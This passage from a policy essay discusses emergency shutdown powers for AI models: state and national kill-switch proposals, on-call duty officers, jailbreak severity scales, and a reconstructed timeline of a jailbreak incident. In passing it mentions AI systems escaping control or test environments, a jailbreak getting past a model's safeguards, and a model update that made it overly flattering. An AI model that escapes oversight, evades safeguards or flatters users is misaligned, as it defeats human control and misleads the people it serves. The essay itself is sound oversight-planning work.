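The objection applies most strongly to California's plan. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, and it could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom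 Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as covering systems that state officials "deem dangerous". If the legislature adopted a standard that vague, a company would have little basis for arguing that an order was wrong.

These are recommendations, so the legislature would have to decide who can give the order, what evidence it requires, how long it lasts and what appeal is allowed. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor may have other priorities. Congress could also block the plan. Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But if a California order survived, it could affect users around the world, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

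In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. For now, British officials worried about an American model would mostly have to ask its developer for help.

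### A switch, but nobody on call

Of these powers and proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act most explicitly requires a technical off switch. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The bill doesn't require them to name anyone who can use the switch, or to take calls at night. Executive Order 14409 requires neither a switch nor a contact. The AI Act requires non-EU developers to have a representative, but the representative doesn't have to be able to withdraw a model. Nothing reported about Anthropic's draft or California's plan suggests that either would require a reachable person with authority.

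The omission in Lieu's bill is surprising because the Department of Homeland Security already requires pipeline operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator it can reach at any hour. The bill's fines for disobeying an order, up to $20 million a day, would give companies a reason to appoint a coordinator anyway. But a daily fine would do little to prevent a five-hour delay while a company looks for an executive.

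*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for such switches, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act. A delay of days seems too pessimistic for a call from the White House, which reached Anthropic's chief executive in little more than an hour. Such a delay is more believable for a rival company or a foreign regulator that has no established contact.

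If nobody at the company acts, officials have no quick way to stop a model themselves. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough to stop it. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. If a company won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out that decision. The fastest way to stop a hosted model is still to reach an employee who has access to the controls and permission to use them.

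## Which arrangements AI developers should adopt

An AI developer doesn't need to wait for a new law to give a night-shift employee permission to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if the system itself fails. The system covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, not the public products that officials are more likely to call about. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to decide, and developers' published rules are vague about who makes that decision at night.

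### Who may withdraw a model today

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect a week after Fable 5 returned gives the final decision on deployment plans to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. This suits the release of a new model, which a company can plan for weeks. But the policy's governance section names no duty officer or alternate for decisions that must be made within the hour.

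OpenAI also leaves release decisions to its leaders. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with emergencies more directly. It describes an incident response plan with procedures for judging severity and alerting internal teams, and response teams that can contain an incident. It lists a call from a regulator as one way OpenAI might learn of a problem, but it doesn't identify who may withdraw a model.

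These rules may change soon. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was tightening its standards (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A month later, Fried and Sabin described a new process for reporting safety issues internally (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has the most complete published arrangement. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it reported having a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and 24-hour contacts at government agencies for each type of risk. It also reported that it had held a live drill within the past year and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI told the same survey that it had on-call rotations and could roll models back globally, which it had done after an update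 made GPT-4o too flattering. The institute lists no comparable details for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have unpublished procedures. Z.ai's answers are self-reported and don't establish that the commander can suspend a model on their own authority, but they suggest that most parts of such an arrangement are feasible for a developer.

Outside reviewers don't always look for a named decision-maker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker NVIDIA 75% for its escalation procedures, citing passages about rolling back a model, ending its availability and holding regular drills. Those passages don't identify who would order these steps.

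### What published proposals add

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that the developer and a government agency each designate contacts who can be reached at all hours by telephone or a monitored email address. The developer would report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency would coordinate any emergency containment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also recommends dedicated channels, along with safeguards that companies prepare in advance for each level of dangerous capability. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* calls on every country to name a contact point that can be reached day and night.

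Ortega's most original proposal is to define an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case". The developer would write this document before releasing a model. It would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Suppose a developer had claimed that its safeguards stop amateurs from using the model to attack the power grid, and then found an amateur getting the model's help with such an attack. Staff on the night shift could report it without first debating how serious it was. Ortega concedes that this definition rewards companies for claiming as little as possible, and suggests that a government body could review the documents before release.

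*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold in companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends defined escalation protocols, regular exercises, and fast, flexible containment measures.

These proposals cover how a warning reaches the company in more detail than who there may act on it. A developer has to decide for itself who may act, starting with how many people it needs in that role.

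### Staffing the seat

Staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 duty officers working 40 hours each, before anyone takes leave. If holidays, illness and training leave each person 44 working weeks a year, the figure rises to about 5. Half an hour of overlap at each of 21 weekly shift changes raises it to about 5.3, so the company should plan for six.

Offices in several time zones would spare people night work but wouldn't reduce the total staffing needed. Anthropic's promised round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports could fill much of the rota, provided that someone checks that the officer's other duties won't interfere with the role during an emergency. Nuclear plants are required to make the same check.

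The duty officer also needs alternates. Suppose the company lists three contacts, each with a 90% chance of answering in time. If their absences are independent, officials have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of reaching at least one of them in time.

But colleagues tend to be unavailable together, because they take the same flight or attend the same company event. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such an event cuts off all three, while each still answers 90% of the time overall. The chance of reaching no one rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 93. Adding a fourth person who attends the same events would hardly help, but keeping one of the three in another city, on a different telephone network, would help much more.

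Developers should give officials one number that rings all of the contacts at once. An official who has to call them in turn, waiting ten minutes for each, loses 20 minutes before trying the third.

The officer needs working access to the controls, or at least an engineer on the same shift who has it. The officer should also be independent of sales, as the person responsible for a drug recall should be. During an emergency, one person should talk to officials while another runs the response. TEPCO's headquarters did not separate these roles during the Fukushima accident.

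### Can a severity scale set the thresholds?

A duty officer needs some measure of how bad a problem is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
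- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The company adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the calculated level, for example because no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

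The capability score depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the June jailbreak was probably CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. But that comparison takes time, and a duty officer may have to act before it is finished. The officer should therefore work from an estimate and record it separately from the calculated score. Otherwise the rule against lowering a score could lock in a hasty guess.

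Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, though the first gives somebody an expert's abilities and the second gives many people very little help. Anthropic's power to raise a level partly addresses this, but it also gives officials and the company another thing to disagree about.

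The government might prefer another scale. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes rating jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. All but depth roughly match Anthropic's axes. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or extended work by an AI agent. Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. The response could then range from a patch to ending public access. Government testing would be more credible than a company's grading of its own product, since the company loses money when the grade is high.

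Some threshold for suspending a model is necessary, because jailbreaks are common and few models would stay available for long if every jailbreak justified a suspension. CNAS notes that within six hours of testing GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request.

Anthropic's scale could be used to set the thresholds for hacking-related jailbreaks if the government agreed to use it and both sides first scored some past cases together. Nuclear plant operators agree on their emergency action levels with the authorities in much the same way. Anthropic's scale wouldn't cover a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, an agent that escapes its test environment, or a user planning violence. For those, a developer would need its own criteria for the same five levels.

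### What the duty officer may do alone

The table gives starting values that a company could adjust after a few drills. Steps that harm more people or are harder to undo require a higher estimated level.

| Step | Can the company undo it? | When the duty officer may act alone | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and pause routine deletion | Yes | Any credible report | 7 days |
| Freeze a named account | Yes | Evidence of dangerous misuse by that account | 72 hours |
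| Tighten an existing safety classifier, lower usage limits or disable one function | Yes, but harmless requests fail in the meantime | Level 2 or higher | 24 hours |
| Limit a model to a list of approved customers | Yes, but some customers' products stop working | Level 3 or higher | 12 hours |
| Suspend a model for everyone | Yes, but the harm to customers may last | Level 4, or level 3 if a verified official asks and no smaller step would work | 12 hours |
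| Give a user's data to officials | No | Never; a lawyer must approve | Doesn't apply |
| Destroy a model | No | Never; the chief executive and board decide | Doesn't apply |

A suspension should also require the engineer on shift to agree. This adds a minute or two and makes it harder for one angry or deceived employee to switch off a product.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. the duty officer learns of a jailbreak that seems to produce working ransomware, and estimates that it is level 3. No official has called. The officer can limit the model to approved customers for 12 hours and must tell senior leaders immediately. The leaders then have until 3 p.m. to renew the restriction, replace it with a narrower one or end it.

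In European medicines law, an urgent restriction stands if regulators don't respond. For a hosted model, it seems better for an urgent measure to lapse unless a leader confirms it, because the disruption to customers grows every hour and nobody should be able to keep a product offline by failing to act. But a dangerous model could then come back online because no leader could be reached. To prevent that, the duty officer could extend a measure once, for the same length of time, if no leader has answered. A measure that the law requires wouldn't lapse.

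When leaders renew a model's suspension, they should agree on the conditions for restarting it. A supervisor at Colonial Pipeline could shut down a pipeline within minutes, but the company took days to restart it.

### What a request has to contain

The duty officer shouldn't act on an incoming call until they have rung back on a number that both sides agreed beforehand. Companies that receive forged police requests need the same precaution. The officer should then ask for five things:

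1. the official's name and office, and whether this is a request or an order (if an order, under which law);
2. the exact step the official wants, for which model and users, and for how long;
3. the harm the official expects, and how soon;
4. something the company can test, such as prompts, outputs or account names;
5. the official's own estimate of the severity level.

The officer reads the demand back, as grid operators do, and asks for it in writing. An email of five lines is enough.

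Some evidence will be secret, so at least one of the contacts should be eligible for a security clearance, as pipeline coordinators must be. If officials still won't share anything the developer can test, the duty officer can tighten a classifier or freeze an account on their word alone, but shouldn't suspend a model for everyone. This limit gives officials a reason to share the evidence they have.

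The company and the government may assign different levels to the same problem. Until both have tested it, the higher estimate should determine which temporary steps are available. This rule should apply only once per incident, and only if the official has put the estimate in writing and included something that can be tested. After the first 12 hours, the government would have to persuade the company's leaders or issue an order.

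These arrangements work more easily if the government has one authorised caller, like the federal on-scene coordinator for an oil spill. CAISI and the NSA would be natural candidates, since CNAS already wants them to receive jailbreak reports. A developer can't stop a cabinet secretary from calling, but it can announce that its duty officer will act under delegated authority only for the agreed caller and that everyone else will be put through to an executive.

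### Grounds for refusing

The duty officer can object to an order only if the company is unable to carry it out or if doing so would break another law. These grounds are close to those that grid rules accept. Otherwise, the company should comply and contest the order afterwards.

A company may also refuse a request if the caller fails verification, the step is far broader than the danger, or the company's tests contradict the evidence. It should not refuse because it would lose revenue or because its chief executive can't be reached. Requests to change what a model tells people about politics or other lawful subjects can wait for the lawyers, and the duty officer should have no authority over them.

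The duty officer should be able to agree alone to a short, reversible step, but should need a senior leader's approval to refuse a verified request at level 3 or 4. A step agreed to by mistake would last up to 12 hours, whereas a mistaken refusal could leave a serious danger in place or provoke an order that lasts for weeks. When the company refuses a request, it should offer the nearest step it is willing and able to take.

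### Logs, reviews and drills

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal posted for criticism, would devote the first six hours mainly to preserving evidence before anyone interprets it. This is sensible because later explanations depend on records that a company may delete automatically. The duty officer's log should include the time of each call, what the official asked for, the estimated level, and who agreed to what. Such a log from 12 June would leave little room for dispute about when officials first called.

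Someone outside the duty officer's line of management should review the decision within a few days. The company should protect the officer from punishment for an honest mistake, as oil-spill law protects responders. It should also publish figures on the requests it receives.

Drills need to include the cloud companies that resell a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should place security duties on the services that host and run models as well as on developers. Before governments do so, a developer could put a small test model that no customer relies on on every reseller's platform, ask each reseller to switch it off at an unannounced hour, and measure how long each takes.

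Developers should test the contact number every month, as nuclear plant operators do. A full drill once or twice a year could include an impostor, an unreachable chief executive, or a demand that the company has no technical means to meet. In some drills, the correct decision should be to do nothing.

### 12 June 2026 under this arrangement

The timeline below shows how the response to the Fable 5 jailbreak might have gone if Anthropic and the government had agreed on these arrangements beforehand. The time of the first contact comes from Politico, and the time of the deadline comes from Axios.

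| Time (Eastern) | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Earlier that week | Amazon's report reaches the duty officer, who estimates a level, asks engineers to try the same prompts on weaker models and alerts CAISI |
| Noon | The authorised caller rings, and the duty officer calls back |
| 12:15 p.m. | An alternate takes over the conversation with officials and asks for the five items |
| 12:30 p.m. | The duty officer tightens Fable 5's existing classifiers |
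| 1:00 p.m. | The caller sets a 90-minute deadline |
| By 2:30 p.m. | If the caller has put level 3 or higher in writing and pointed to Amazon's report, the duty officer suspends Fable 5 until 2:30 a.m. |
| Evening | Engineers go through their test results with CAISI, and Anthropic's leaders decide whether to renew the suspension |

Under this arrangement, the search for Amodei would not have mattered. More importantly, the company could have paused the model without conceding that the jailbreak was serious, because a disagreement would routinely have led to a 12-hour suspension. Instead, Amodei had to choose between withdrawing a flagship product on evidence he thought weak and defying the White House.

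The earlier exchange with CAISI might have changed even more. If officials had received Anthropic's comparison with weaker models before Friday, they might not have set a deadline. But the engineers may not have finished the comparison by then, since Anthropic published the results only at the end of June.

The evidence rule might also have kept Mythos 5 out of the demand. An official would have had to explain the demand for each model, and the jailbreak was a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

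Officials could still have refused to write down any evidence, since their letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons. In that case the duty officer would have tightened the classifiers, and the decision about suspension would have gone to Amodei, as it did in reality. If the White House's real worry was Chinese access to Mythos, pausing Fable 5 wouldn't have satisfied it either.

The arrangement also would not have helped Anthropic apply a rule about nationality. Once the letter arrived at 5:21, the models had to be shut off for everyone. Resellers who had practised the shutdown might have cut the time it took from under five hours to perhaps one, but customers would only have lost access sooner. The long negotiation over new safeguards would probably still have followed, and the distrust left over from the Pentagon dispute would probably have remained.

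### Objections to delegating

The most worrying objection is that officials will find it easier to coerce a duty officer than a chief executive. An officer alone at 3 a.m. may agree to anything a forceful caller demands. Once officials know the table, they may also classify every problem as level 3.

Written limits help with the first danger because the officer can truthfully say that a longer suspension is beyond their authority, which a chief executive on the phone with half a dozen senior officials can't. Letting the government's estimate justify only one temporary suspension per incident helps with the second, though an official could still invent a new incident. The company would see the pattern in its log and could withdraw the delegation, but a government determined to abuse the channel would get some suspensions first.

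Pausing a model for a false alarm causes losses, but a rough calculation suggests that short pauses are tolerable. Fable 5 was off for about 18 days, or 432 hours. If losses grow in proportion to time, a 12-hour pause causes a thirty-sixth of the losses. It is therefore worth making if it has more than about a 3% chance of preventing an 18-day shutdown, even if it averts no real danger. The calculation favors pausing too much if customers leave after any interruption or if each concession invites more requests. A developer that pauses models every month should raise its thresholds for pausing.

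Delegation can also make it unclear who is responsible. If the duty officer suspends a model while the chief executive is negotiating to keep it running, officials may not know whom to believe. A nuclear plant's emergency director stays in charge until someone formally takes over, and the same rule would work here. An executive who wanted to reverse the duty officer's decision would first have to take over formally, and the log would record when. The chief executive remains answerable for the table and for the choice of duty officer. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would be an obvious person to renew or end a suspension, since that officer already approves deployment decisions.

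The main problem for small developers is cost. Six duty officers at $500,000 each, a deliberately high guess, would cost $3 million a year. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would regulate only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The duty officers would cost a company earning $500 million 0.6% of its revenue, but they would make up almost a third of the staff at a start-up with 20 employees.

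A start-up could instead have three people take turns carrying a phone, though if they are founders who travel together, the chance of reaching any of them will be much lower than 0.999. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could act as a point of contact for national security agencies. A similar body could answer calls for smaller companies at low cost, though it couldn't suspend their models.

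Revenue is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a company's models are. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. A small company whose model could help with a serious attack needs somebody on call, even if it can't afford six people to staff a phone line.
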